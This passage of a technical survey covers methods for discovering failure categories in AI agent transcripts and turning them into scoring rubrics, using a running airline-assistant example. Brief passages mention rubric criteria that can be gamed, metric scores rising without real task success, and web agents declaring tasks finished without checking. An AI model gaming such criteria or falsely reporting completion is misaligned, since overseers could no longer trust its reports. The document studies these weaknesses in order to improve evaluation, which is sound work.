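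In the 2025 version, the researchers used the metrics to improve agents over several rounds. The table gives the average metric score and the share of tasks completed, both in per cent.

| Round | Baba-Is-AI: metrics | Baba-Is-AI: success | WebVoyager: metrics | WebVoyager: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8 | 33.3 | 45.9 | 34.8 |
| 1 | 28.2 | 40.0 | 53.8 | 35.5 |
| 2 | 40.7 | 44.4 | 61.3 | 38.1 |
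| 3 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 69.9 | 39.7 |

Baba-Is-AI is a puzzle game in which the player pushes word blocks to change the rules, for example breaking up "wall is stop" to walk through walls. In each round, the researchers commented on 18 transcripts from 6 of the game's 40 tasks. Two of the researchers then rewrote the agent's prompt by hand to raise its scores on the metrics, without considering its success rate. The number of metrics grew from four to nine, and coverage rose from 65% to 92%. The success figures in the table closely match those given elsewhere for the 34 tasks the researchers had not commented on. For all 40 tasks, Zhu and colleagues give the starting success rate as 30% in one place and 25% in another, and the final rate as 55%.

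The agent clearly improved, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the metrics, because the researchers did not test a prompt revised with the same effort but without the metrics. In the last revision, they also gave the agent map coordinates instead of directions relative to its own position, which may have helped by itself.

The WebVoyager experiment has a better comparison, between two ways of choosing transcripts for further training. Training an agent on the 10% of transcripts with the highest total metric scores raised its success rate by 4.9 points. Choosing transcripts with a judge that scored only whether the agent had reached its goal produced no significant improvement. But the average metric score rose by 24 points over the same rounds, so most of the improvement on the metrics did not turn into completed tasks.

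Some weaknesses did not improve at all with better prompts. On MiniHack, success rose from 0% to 25% in two revisions, but four of the nine metrics stayed at zero. One of these concerned pushing boulders, which the agent still pushed into corners after more than ten examples of boulders stuck there.

For the 2026 version, Zhu and colleagues repeated the Baba-Is-AI experiment using one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play the game, write the metrics and revise the prompt. People supplied only the comments. The model wrote five metrics in the first stage, five more in the second and one in the third. The researchers report a 20% gain in success, but the success rate dipped in the third stage, which they attribute to the agent overthinking. A team that tracks only its metrics could miss such a dip in success.

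*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) uses comments that reviewers attach to particular passages of a text, such as a research proposal. A model drafts a rubric from these comments, uses it to predict the comment on each marked passage and compares its predictions with what the reviewers wrote. Where they differ, the model can rewrite, split, merge or delete existing criteria. A judge scores each prediction from 0 to 10 on whether it raises the same concern as the reviewer at the same level of detail, so this test, unlike coverage, penalises vagueness.

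On new texts from nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.93 after revision, so revising the draft added little. The largest gains came on tasks where a language model had written the texts and the comments followed an existing rubric, such as cybersecurity, where the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43. On real reviews of research proposals, it rose only from 3.00 to 3.42, which is within the variation between runs. The model is also given the passage the reviewer marked, so the test doesn't show whether the rubric would help anyone find the problem.

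### Problems that nobody mentioned

AutoLibra counts a trait as redundant whenever the reviewer's comment doesn't mention it. The judge may have made a mistake or marked the same behaviour under two overlapping metrics, but it may also have found a real problem that the reviewer left out. Suppose a member of the airline's staff comments only on the assistant's rudeness, and the judge correctly notes that the assistant also failed to mention the baggage fee. This raises redundancy. If it happens often, the search will favour a set of metrics that leaves out baggage fees, provided that coverage is about the same.

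Short comments alone can make redundancy high. If the judge finds four traits in the average transcript and the average comment contains 1.5 aspects, at most 1.5 of the four traits can match. Redundancy then can't fall below 62.5%, however good the metrics are. The reported figures are near this level, at 47% to 59% on Baba-Is-AI and 61% to 71% on MiniHack. To interpret them, someone would have to read a sample of the unmatched traits and count how many describe something that happened.

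The comments also reflect the people who wrote them. Five of the researchers wrote all of them except those for CoGym, where 197 transcripts came with comments from users. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the reviewers' experience affects the metrics, and they warn that the metrics could reflect biases of the models that extract them. For the datasets the researchers commented on, the same small group also wrote the held-back comments, so the small loss of coverage there shows that the metrics carry over to new transcripts but doesn't show whether they would satisfy new reviewers.

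Reviewers can't see some failures. WebVoyager attributes 25% of its agent's failures to visual grounding, meaning that the agent misread what was on the screen. AutoLibra has no metric for this because its reviewers and models worked from text versions of the transcripts. Grouping methods that need no comments don't depend on what a reviewer notices, but they would also miss these failures without the screenshots.

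## Finding failure categories in transcripts without human comments

When transcripts have no human comments, a language model first has to describe what went wrong in each one, as a reviewer would have done. The model or a statistical program then groups the descriptions into failure categories. Both steps need checking, because even good grouping can't correct bad descriptions.

### Describing what went wrong

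In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026) show a model the task, the correct answer and the system's answer, and prompt it for the most important problem. To test this, they wrote their own explanations of the faults in 297 outputs from tasks such as translation, question answering and parsing pizza orders. GPT-4o's explanation matched theirs in 66% of cases. An open model with 32 billion parameters did about as well, but one with 1.5 billion matched in only 31%.

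In some mismatches, GPT-4o's description was true but shallow. When a length limit had cut an answer short, for example, GPT-4o reported that the answer was incomplete, which wouldn't lead a developer to the length limit.

The researchers ran the model only on outputs that had already scored badly, because it tended to invent problems in correct ones. The airline should therefore start with its 60 bad conversations. Asking for several problems per output also caused trouble, since GPT-4o tended to list three regardless of the output. But if the assistant was rude and also quoted the wrong fee, a limit of one problem per conversation would miss one of the two. Chirkova and colleagues argue that recurring problems will show up in other outputs, which is reasonable for common failures but not for rare ones.

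False descriptions can also form their own group. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse biological data, set aside three automatically discovered groups because they contained no agent failures.

### Clustering by similarity

Statistical clustering takes less computation than other ways of grouping thousands of descriptions. A small model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. K-means, the usual algorithm, places a set number of centres among the embeddings and assigns each text to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its texts' embeddings, and repeats the assigning and moving until the groups stop changing.

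*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses this method to study conversations with its assistant Claude. A model answers one question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted. Clio clusters the answers with k-means, and a model then writes a title and summary for each cluster. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

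Failures are harder to group than topics, because a description of a failure usually mentions the task as well. K-means can therefore group failures by task, which is why AutoLibra abandoned it. Clio's approach suggests that embedding the answer to a narrow question about the assistant's behaviour, and leaving out the subject of the conversation, would partly solve this problem.

Descriptions of failures all sound somewhat alike, so *ProbeAgent* (2026) reduces the part that their embeddings share to make differences in cause count for more. It then compares the average similarity within each group of descriptions with the similarity between any member and the closest outsider. If the gap is too small, it splits the group.

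*FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail at them and gives little weight to the tasks' wording. This produced 25 groups, most of which contained tasks from more than one benchmark. The groups overlapped heavily, with a silhouette score of 0.119, where 1 means clean separation. The method also needs many models attempting the same tasks, but the airline has only one assistant.

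Any clustering method needs a setting for how finely to divide the data. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), the organisers' report on a contest for industrial agents, merged failure titles whose embeddings lay within a distance of 0.35. It warns that the result is sensitive to this threshold and to the embedding model, and that titles leave out context.

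### Grouping with a language model

A language model can also read the descriptions and decide which belong together. Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, part of the documentation for the transcript-analysis tool Docent, gives an example. One model call per transcript summarises the agent's mistakes, then a single call sorts all the summaries into five to ten categories. The user can then regroup the transcripts within the largest categories until each failure is common in the data and specific enough to suggest a fix. Transluce no longer recommends relying mainly on Docent's older clustering feature, which grouped a rubric's verdicts.

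Putting every description into one call is simple, but it can fail on long lists. When Chirkova and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o, the model grouped 100 synthetic descriptions perfectly but did little better than chance on 1,000. Their own method gives the model one description at a time, along with the current list of categories, and the model either assigns the description to an existing category or starts a new one.

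In the airline example, "quoted a $50 change fee instead of $75" would start the first category. The method might then add "quoted last year's baggage price" to that category or start a second one. It never merges or splits categories later, so the order of the conversations can affect the final list.

The table uses the adjusted Rand index to compare these methods' groupings with people's. The index is based on how many pairs of items both groupings put together or both separate. A score of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

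| Method | Real outputs | Synthetic descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one at a time | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, all at once | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2 Flash, one at a time | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2 Flash, all at once | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, one at a time | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all at once | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| K-means | 0.05 | 0.44 |

The language models did better than k-means, except for the small Qwen model when it grouped everything at once. No method came close to the human groupings on real outputs. The synthetic descriptions were easier to group because they were rewordings of a fixed list of problems. On the real outputs, about a third of the descriptions were wrong, and people can reasonably group the same problems in different ways. For the pizza orders, the model merged "wrong topping" and "wrong variables" into one category of mislabelled items. The airline could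 still use such a list to find problems, but it shouldn't trust the number of cases given for each category.

Even a rough list of failure categories can help. In the first report on a set of questions about dates, the largest category, with 29 cases, was correct answers that the test had marked wrong. The system had written out the date along with the letter of its chosen option, but the test accepted only the letter. Two rounds of fixes based on such reports raised the score from 4% to 62%.

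*CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) separates naming the categories from sorting critiques into them. A judge writes a critique of each output, and a model summarises the critiques. The model then proposes a list of recurring issues from a batch of summaries and matches every critique to one or more of them. The order of the outputs should matter less here because the list is complete before the sorting starts, but an issue missing from the batch never gets onto the list. Twelve practitioners rated the tool 4.33 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.16 for revealing issues they had overlooked, but the study did not check whether the issues were real.

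### Batch-by-batch coding with AutoTraceGT

AutoTraceGT, Lu and colleagues' system for automating grounded theory, keeps a list of categories, called a codebook, and revises it after every batch of transcripts.

In the first step, open coding, a model reads one transcript in chunks of 50 messages and passes a short memo from each chunk to the next. For every episode of behaviour, it records a code of two to five words, the span of steps and a short quotation as evidence. In an airline conversation, it might record the code "confirms without checking" for messages 14 to 16, with the quotation "Your booking is complete!"

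The prompt requires a code that names a kind of behaviour. If an agent lists the same directory three times, "re-examines same ground without advancing" is a better code than "requests directory listing repeatedly". The prompt also bans stock terms such as "hallucination". The codes leave out the task's subject, so they should be less likely than ordinary descriptions to be sorted by task.

Next, a model groups the codes from a batch of 30 transcripts into categories. It gives each category a definition, a list of supporting codes and a note of whether the category appears in failed transcripts, successful ones or both. It sets aside codes that fit no category.

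The note about outcomes is useful because similar behaviour can precede success or failure. Web-browsing agents tended to succeed when they clicked a visible button, but tended to fail when they clicked and then declared the task finished without checking. The airline could check whether a proposed failure category is just as common in its 140 good conversations.

A third model compares the batch's categories with the codebook. It can add a new category, merge it into an existing one, split a category or flag one for attention, and it logs its reasons. The prompt encourages merging. In one run on a coding agent, a category for edits that failed or broke the code began with 9 supporting examples. The model merged ten later proposals into it, and it had 84 examples by the tenth version.

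The process stops when two batches in a row add no new categories. Suppose the airline divides its 60 bad conversations into batches of ten, a size that Lu and colleagues found gave much the same codebooks as batches of 30. If the first five batches add 9, 4, 2, 0 and 0 new categories, the process stops after 50 conversations with 15 categories. If the fifth batch had added even one, the airline would have run out of conversations before meeting the stopping rule.

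This example treats a batch as quiet only if it adds no new categories. Lu and colleagues in one place describe the threshold as a number of new categories, but in their experiments they set a 20% limit on the share of the codebook manager's actions that were additions. If the manager took twelve actions on the airline's third batch and two were additions, the share would be 17%. That batch would count as quiet despite its two new categories, and the process would stop after the fourth batch.

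This seems to happen in practice. In 12 runs on coding transcripts, the median share of additions at the end was 5.6% and the highest was 16.7%, so at least half the runs were still adding categories when they stopped.

### How AutoTraceGT compares with human lists

Lu and colleagues compared their codebooks with failure categories that experts wrote for three benchmarks. Recall is the share of the experts' categories that match one in the codebook, and precision is the share of the codebook's categories that match one on the experts' list. The last column gives the recall of a simpler method, in which one model call read as many transcripts as fit in its context window.

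| Benchmark | Experts' categories | AutoTraceGT's categories | Recall | Precision | Recall, single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 15 | 20 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 11 | 17 | 73.7% | 63.2% | 54.5% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 10 | 13 | 90.9% | 88.9% | 63.6% |

AutoTraceGT therefore found most of the categories the experts had found, and more of them than the single call did. Some of its advantage may come from reading more transcripts and producing longer lists, which have more chances to match. Its recall also doesn't correspond to a whole number of the experts' categories on any of the three benchmarks, so the figures are best read as approximate.

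GPT-5 decided which categories matched. Two graduate students checked 100 of its decisions and counted more pairs as matches than GPT-5 had, so the true recall may be slightly higher. They also reviewed the 17 AutoTraceGT categories that had no match. Both considered all 17 to be real behaviours, and they agreed that 14 were related to failure. In one of these categories, the agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before.

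It is less clear that the codebooks for these benchmarks reached saturation. Lu and colleagues report about 500 transcripts per benchmark in one place, but elsewhere list 100 for ALFWorld and 50 each for the other two. Fifty transcripts in batches of 30 would make only two batches. The first batch always adds categories, so there could not have been two batches in a row without new ones.

The codebooks were stable across repeated runs. Lu and colleagues ran each of 12 combinations of dataset and model three times on different transcripts. The median embedding similarity was 0.929 between codebooks from the same combination and 0.791 between codebooks from different combinations. But two codebooks can be very similar overall and still differ in one rare category.

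Codebooks that different models built from the same dataset also overlapped more than expected by chance. All four models came from OpenAI's GPT family, though, so they may miss the same failures. Runs with Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the coding transcripts also met the stopping rule but produced a median of only 11 categories.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the categories could predict failure from the first half of a transcript. They scored GPT-5-mini's codebook and ten k-means clusters by the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, where 0 is chance. The codebook did much better for web browsing (0.37 against 0.18) and slightly better for coding (0.35 against 0.31), but worse for customer service (0.15 against 0.27). The airline's assistant most resembles the customer service case, so it would be worth running both methods.

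A complete codebook cost between $0.74 and $1.91 with GPT-5-mini. For comparison, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) developed the nine failure categories in *AGENTRX* by hand. Their annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on each transcript, or 62.5 hours for all 170.

### AdaMAST and the agreement gate

Categories that look sensible in a codebook can still be too vague to apply consistently. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, therefore have several models test the categories on new transcripts before anyone uses them. Their system, AdaMAST, sorts failures into three fixed areas, depending on whether the developer would need to repair the software around the agents, change one agent's role or supply knowledge about the task. Models write the categories within each area.

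In the analysis phase, models identify the subject matter and the agents' roles, while a program that doesn't use a language model finds warning signs such as loops and refusals. In the curation phase, models propose categories for each area. They can start from general expectations about what goes wrong in such systems, but they keep a category only if the transcripts support it. The consolidation phase removes duplicates and checks for gaps. Over 203 runs, the median number of categories fell from 24 to 20.

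In the last phase, the agreement gate, four models independently look for errors in five transcripts that AdaMAST held back. They keep the errors that at least two of them found, assign each to an area and a category, and discuss their disagreements for up to two rounds. AdaMAST accepts the categories if Cohen's kappa, averaged over all pairs of models, reaches 0.75 and they cover enough of the errors. Otherwise it merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. It can revise the categories in the same ways later, as the agents change.

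Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that the gate tests whether models apply the list consistently, not whether the list is correct. Suppose all four models apply the rule that airlines must refund any ticket cancelled within 24 hours, but this airline's policy excludes flights that leave within a week. The models would all mark the assistant's correct refusals as failures, so kappa could be 1 even though the category was wrong.

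The gate is also easier to pass than a reader might expect from a kappa of 0.75. The kappa measures agreement on the three areas, so two models can choose different categories within an area and still count as agreeing. The models also discuss their answers and share notes from earlier rounds, which should make their labels more similar.

To test correctness, Cemri and colleagues used TRAIL, a collection of 117 transcripts that four software engineers had annotated using 20 hand-made categories. A panel of four models labelled the transcripts twice with the same prompts, once using TRAIL's categories and once using AdaMAST's 29. Agreement with the engineers' labels, measured by kappa, was higher with AdaMAST's categories (0.682) than with the hand-made ones (0.516), even though the engineers had used the hand-made ones.

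Here too, kappa measures agreement on three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system failures). For the 20 detailed categories, it was only about 0.34, even after the panel had cited evidence and discussed its labels. The 0.682 also depends on counting a failure when any one of the four models reports it. When two had to report it, kappa fell to 0.500, although discussion and cited evidence raised it to 0.725. The test supports using AdaMAST's list to find the general area of a failure, but gives much less support for the detailed categories.

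Writing new categories for each system appears worthwhile, since the lists AdaMAST produced for six subject areas overlapped by an average of only 14% between pairs. But the benefit over a good general list can be small. A coding agent solved 35 of 50 problems when it checked its work against AdaMAST's categories, 34 when it used an older list of 14 general failures, and 25 with no checks.

### When a list of failures biases the reader

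Cemri and colleagues also had models predict whether an agent had solved a mathematics problem. With AdaMAST's list in the prompt, a model with 27 billion parameters reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successful and failed attempts) of about 0.92, compared with 0.90 without it. When the models had to go through the list one category at a time and cite evidence for each failure before giving a verdict, balanced accuracy fell by 0.13 to 0.24.

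The models had found real flaws in the agent's intermediate steps and predicted failure even when the final answer was right. For example, the airline's assistant might search for flights on the wrong date, notice the mistake and book the right one. A reader with a list of failures would tick "searches the wrong date" and might call the whole conversation bad. The models still ranked most successful attempts above failed ones, so a more lenient threshold might correct much of this bias towards predicting failure. A failure category records that something went wrong along the way, and whether that should lower the assistant's score is a separate decision.

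### How broad a category should be

Broad categories are easier to apply consistently, as the TRAIL results suggest. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap for a list that experts wrote by hand for research agents. The judge's kappa with human labels was 0.83 for four root causes and 0.75 for 45 detailed patterns. But broad categories are less useful for deciding what to fix. "Gives wrong information" would cover half of the airline's complaints, and no single change would fix them all.

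The number of categories also depends on the instructions. When Lu and colleagues removed the preference for merging categories, the codebook for the coding agent grew from 20 categories to 26, while the share of additions stayed at about 13%. Both lists met the stopping rule, so saturation can't show which level of detail is right.

Lu and colleagues' prompt for matching categories contains a better test, which is whether fixing one failure would also fix the other. The transcripts may not show whether a wrong change fee and a wrong baggage fee come from the same outdated table, so the airline might have to ask its developers.

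ProbeAgent also checks each category's description, which has to fit every failure in the group and exclude the most similar failures outside it. If the description fails either condition, the group remains unresolved. This would catch a description such as "gives wrong information" that fits its own group but also fits neighbouring groups.

### Rare failures

If the assistant cancels the wrong person's ticket in 1% of conversations, the chance that a random batch of 200 contains no example is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A method that looks for recurring failures needs at least two examples, and the chance of getting fewer than two is about 40%. The airline would need 299 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

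Saturation therefore doesn't prove that a list is complete. In the earlier example, the airline stopped after two batches of ten produced no new categories. A failure that occurs in 5% of bad conversations would be missing from both batches 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). There may also be many rare failures. If ten of them each occur in 1% of conversations, a batch of 200 will miss at least one about three times in four.

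The Chao1 estimator, which comes from ecology, uses the categories already found to estimate how many are missing. It squares the number of categories seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. If four of the airline's 15 categories appeared once and two appeared twice, the estimate would be 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 more categories. When Lu and colleagues chose each batch based on the current codebook instead of at random, they found about 99% of the categories by this estimator, but took longer to reach saturation. The estimate is a lower bound on the number of categories, so the true share may be smaller, and it can't account for failures that the model doesn't recognise.

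Some methods discard rare failures after finding them. Clio removes clusters with too few conversations or accounts to protect users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on that privacy, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. With that limit, the airline's 60 bad conversations could form only one cluster, if each conversation belongs to only one.

Recording minor failures can help identify categories that matter in other systems. Barke and colleagues' annotators marked every failure in a transcript before deciding which one was decisive. Their categories therefore included invalid tool calls, which were never the decisive failure in the three systems used to build the categories. An invalid tool call was later the decisive failure in one of 45 transcripts from other systems.

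The mix of failures in their results also depended heavily on the setting. In retail customer service, missing information from the user was the decisive failure in 33% of failed transcripts, but it was never decisive for agents working with websites and files. Safety rules or blocked access were decisive in 20% of those agents' failed transcripts and in none from customer service. Collecting more transcripts from one setting would therefore do little to reveal the failures of another.

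A random sample may miss failures that are rare but serious. To find them, the airline's staff can list the mistakes they most fear, such as cancelling the wrong ticket, and have a model search every conversation for each one.

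## From failure category to usable scoring criterion

To score conversations on a failure category, a judge needs to know which ones to check and what would settle the matter. Suppose the airline's model has grouped nine of the 60 bad conversations under "books before confirming the price". Turning the name around gives a quick criterion:

> The assistant communicates prices clearly and confirms all details before booking.

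Two judges could easily disagree about this. "Clearly" has no definition. Price and other details share one verdict, so a judge can't record that the assistant got the price right and the date wrong. Nothing covers a customer who asks about fares and leaves without buying. A better version takes four lines:

- Applies when the assistant submits a booking that charges the customer. Otherwise, answer "not applicable".
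- Pass if, before submitting, the assistant stated the total price with all fees and the customer then agreed to it.
- Fail if the assistant submitted the booking without that agreement. "Book me the cheapest one", written before any price appeared, does not count.
- Quote the message with the price and the customer's reply, and give the position of the booking call in the transcript.

### Condition, evidence and scale

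The condition affects the score as well as the verdicts. If the assistant submitted bookings in 90 of the 200 conversations and failed this criterion in nine of them, its pass rate is 90%. Counting the other 110 conversations as passes would raise the rate to 95.5%, and it would rise further if more customers only asked about fares.

The information available to the judge matters as much as the rubric's wording. Hasanbeig and colleagues had a judge grade spreadsheets that the solvers had saved without computed values. When it graded the same files three times with rubrics from their pipeline, its pass-or-fail verdict changed on 14.5% to 16.5% of outputs. With the same rubrics, but with the values first calculated in Excel, that figure fell by 7 to 8 percentage points, and the share of wrong outputs that passed fell by 16 to 18 points. The airline's judge likewise needs the tool calls to tell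 when the assistant booked, and the fee table to tell whether a quoted fee is right.

The price criterion is binary because half an agreement is no use to the customer. Judges may also handle yes-or-no questions better. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, judges matched human graders with an F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 on binary verdicts, but only 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also give partial credit. Part of that gap comes from adding a third label, since random guessing scores about 0.50 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement between people and models on a scale of 0 to 5 and the weakest on 0 to 10, so a short scale can work. For a quality that varies by degree, such as how well the assistant explains the fare rules, the airline could use three levels and describe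 each one.

### Nine kinds of defect

The faults in the quick criterion are common and have names. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RIFT, a taxonomy of rubric defects. RIFT's current version, from October 2026, lists nine defects, and the table gives an invented airline example of each.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective | "The assistant explains prices clearly" |
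| Ungrounded | "The change fee is correct", when the judge has no fee table |
| Non-atomic (bundled) | "The assistant states the price, repeats the date and is polite", with a single verdict |
| Missing | No criterion covers baggage fees |
| Rigid | "The assistant writes 'Your total is' before the amount" |
| Redundant | "States the price before payment" and "Takes payment only after stating the price" |
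| Hackable | "The assistant mentions the price at least three times" |
| Misaligned | "The assistant offers a hotel with every flight" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Five points for politeness and one for agreeing the price |

An earlier version had eight categories. It treated rigid and misaligned criteria as one defect and had no category for weights. It also included "low signal", for rubrics that give nearly the same score to answers of clearly different quality.

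Aich and colleagues used Glaser and Strauss's method to derive the list from 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. In the first of four rounds, three experts wrote free-form critiques of each rubric, GPT-5.2 proposed defects based on the critiques, and the experts revised them. In later rounds, the experts labelled new rubrics with the current list and noted anything it missed. They stopped when they agreed that further rubrics added nothing new. GPT-5.2's instructions were to aim for seven to ten categories and to merge categories when in doubt, so the count of nine partly reflects those instructions.

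To test whether a program can recognise the defects, the researchers planted 720 of them in clean rubrics. They then took 17 measurements of each damaged rubric, such as how relevant its criteria were to the task and whether any repeated each other. A simple classifier using these measurements correctly identified the planted defect 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a frontier model that read the rubric and 12.5% for guessing. But the researchers planted only one kind of defect at a time, and acknowledge that real defects are subtler and overlap.

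One measurement moved in the wrong direction when two criteria were merged into one. The rubric's average relevance rose, because a merged criterion relates to more of the task. A program that revised rubrics to maximise average relevance would therefore keep merging criteria.

### Defects in medical benchmarks

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) applied the eight-defect version to three medical benchmarks. Most of their detailed results concern HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 physician-written criteria for 525 conversations. GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid, 40.7% as subjective, 29.6% as bundled and 23.3% as ungrounded. It also flagged 97.7% of the conversations as missing a criterion.

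These rates reflect the detector as much as the rubrics. Across five models, the share of criteria flagged as bundled ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the share of rubrics flagged as hackable from 1.6% to 41.9%. The average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the defect, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 when models applied the same criteria to answers. Models can therefore agree on how to apply a criterion while disagreeing about whether it is a good one. A majority of the five still flagged 55.9% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid, but no clinician checked those labels. The airline could use such flags to decide which criteria to reread, but shouldn't edit a criterion just because one model flagged it.

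Dixit and Hosseini measured the effect on scores only for bundling. They split each bundled criterion into separate ones, divided its points equally among them and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Suppose a criterion gives six points for doing at least one of three things, and an answer does exactly one. After the split, the answer earns two points instead of six. If the criterion instead requires all three and the answer does two, its score rises from zero to four.

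The scores changed as predicted. In HealthBench Professional conversations with an "at least one" criterion, splitting lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the model and the judge. Splitting "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points in the conversations that had them. Splitting both kinds lowered six models' scores on the whole benchmark by 0.6 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged. On LiveMedBench, the effects were under one point. On MentalHealthBench, most scores rose because 53% of its "at least one" criteria are penalties, and splitting a penalty reduces the deduction.

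Bundling therefore matters more to someone who relies on an absolute score, such as a pass mark, than to someone ranking models. A change in score also doesn't prove that the original was wrong, as Dixit and Hosseini point out, because the physician may have meant "at least one". The airline's price criterion looks like a bundle because it requires the assistant to state a price and get the customer's agreement. Splitting it would give half credit to an assistant that quoted $300 and booked before the customer could answer. The two parts belong together because stating the price doesn't protect the customer unless the assistant also waits for their agreement.

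### Overlap and weights

The new price criterion overlaps with the manager's first one, that the assistant states the price before taking payment. Any booking that passes the new criterion also passes the old one, and an assistant that never mentions the price fails both, which counts one mistake twice. RIFT's test for redundancy is to remove a criterion and see whether anything goes unmeasured. Removing the manager's first criterion leaves nothing unmeasured, so the airline should drop it. The airline should keep the second criterion, about repeating the date, route and names, because an assistant can agree the price and still book the wrong day.

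The rubric writers for *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) followed a similar rule, that criteria should not overlap and should together cover everything that matters. In practice, good answers tend to be good in several ways at once. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 between its five criteria, which suggests that they measure only two or three underlying qualities. Yet each criterion contributed something distinct to the decision to accept or reject a piece of work. A correlation is a reason to look for redundancy, which the removal test can then confirm or rule out.

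Equal weights cause a different problem. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) shows that several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one. RIFT's example is a rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a project. The rubric gives five points each for the filename, one statistic and clear headings, but only one point for the right recommendation, so a memo with the wrong recommendation can score 15 out of 16.

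Experts also give criteria the wrong weights. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of how essential each criterion was. Of the 48 rubrics they could score, 10 tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. Rereading the criteria would not reveal this, because well-written criteria can still have the wrong weights. When the researchers changed only the weights, 16 of their 17 measurements stayed the same.

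A quick way to check the weights is to calculate the highest score a conversation can get while failing the most important criterion. The airline now has four criteria. If they have equal weights, an assistant that charges a customer without their agreement can still score 75%, enough to pass if the pass mark is 70%. Doubling the weight of the price criterion lowers that maximum to 60%. Alternatively, the airline could make the criterion a gate, so that any conversation that fails it fails overall. A gate suits criteria that the judge applies reliably, because a single false alarm would fail a good conversation.

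### Repairing a rubric against varied attempts

Some defects become visible only when a judge applies the rubric. RubricCraft, the system that Hasanbeig and colleagues built for spreadsheet tasks, uses four model-driven roles to find and repair them. A solver produces several attempts at a task, ideally with different models and settings, because attempts that are all equally good reveal little. A grader marks every attempt on every criterion and cites its evidence. An analyser then looks for four patterns in the resulting grid:

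- An attempt does what the user wanted but fails a criterion, so the criterion may be unfair.
- Attempts differ in a way that matters, but no criterion covers the difference.
- Every attempt gets the same verdict on a criterion, so it may be unnecessary.
- The verdict changes when the grader repeats its work, so the evidence may not settle the question.

A fixer rewrites, adds, merges or deletes criteria while keeping the total points constant. RubricCraft accepts the rubric if it is fair, complete and concise enough for most attempts, and if any remaining defect would change the grade by less than a set amount (0.8 of 4 points in the experiments). Otherwise it tries again.

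The design calls for regrading the same attempts after each edit, so that any change in score comes from the rubric. The main experiment instead generated one new attempt per task in every round. RubricCraft accepted 99% of the rubrics within two repairs, but these repairs left grading unchanged.

A second experiment did regrade fixed attempts, which came from three model families. It changed 29 rubrics and the single-attempt version changed 30, but they had only nine in common, so varied attempts expose different defects. It is less certain that the repairs made grading more accurate. On 105 outputs that the benchmark counts as wrong, the repaired rubrics passed 40.6% and the unrepaired ones 32.7%. Some of those outputs may have deserved to pass, because AI reviewers found errors in the benchmark's reference solution on 11 of the 19 tasks they audited. Others passed because of bad repairs.

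### Testing one criterion at a time

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, test each proposed criterion on two pairs of answers written to test it. They start with an empty rubric for a single question, and a model proposes criteria one at a time. For the first pair, a model writes an answer that satisfies the new criterion, then edits it to violate only that criterion. For the second, a model writes the best answer it can while violating the criterion, then edits it to comply. A comparator model judges which answer in each pair is better. They keep the criterion only if the comparator prefers the complying answer in both pairs.

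The paper's example shows why testing a criterion on one pair of answers isn't enough. The question is which of several numbers is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate steps of reasoning. Removing the steps from an answer that meets the criterion leaves only "Answer: (C)", which looks worse, so the criterion passes the first comparison. But an answer written without the criterion can justify the choice in one sentence, and splitting that sentence into two steps doesn't improve the answer. The criterion fails this second comparison, so the system rejects it.

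At the airline, the criterion "offers at least three flights before booking" might fail in the same way. Deleting the list of flights from a conversation leaves the customer with no choice. But if the assistant has asked what time suits the customer and found the one flight that fits, offering two more doesn't help.

Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The better answer scored higher 79.2% of the time on average, compared with 71.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one pass and 76.0% for the best competing method. With only the first kind of pair, the figure was 76.1%, and with only the second, it was 77.3%.

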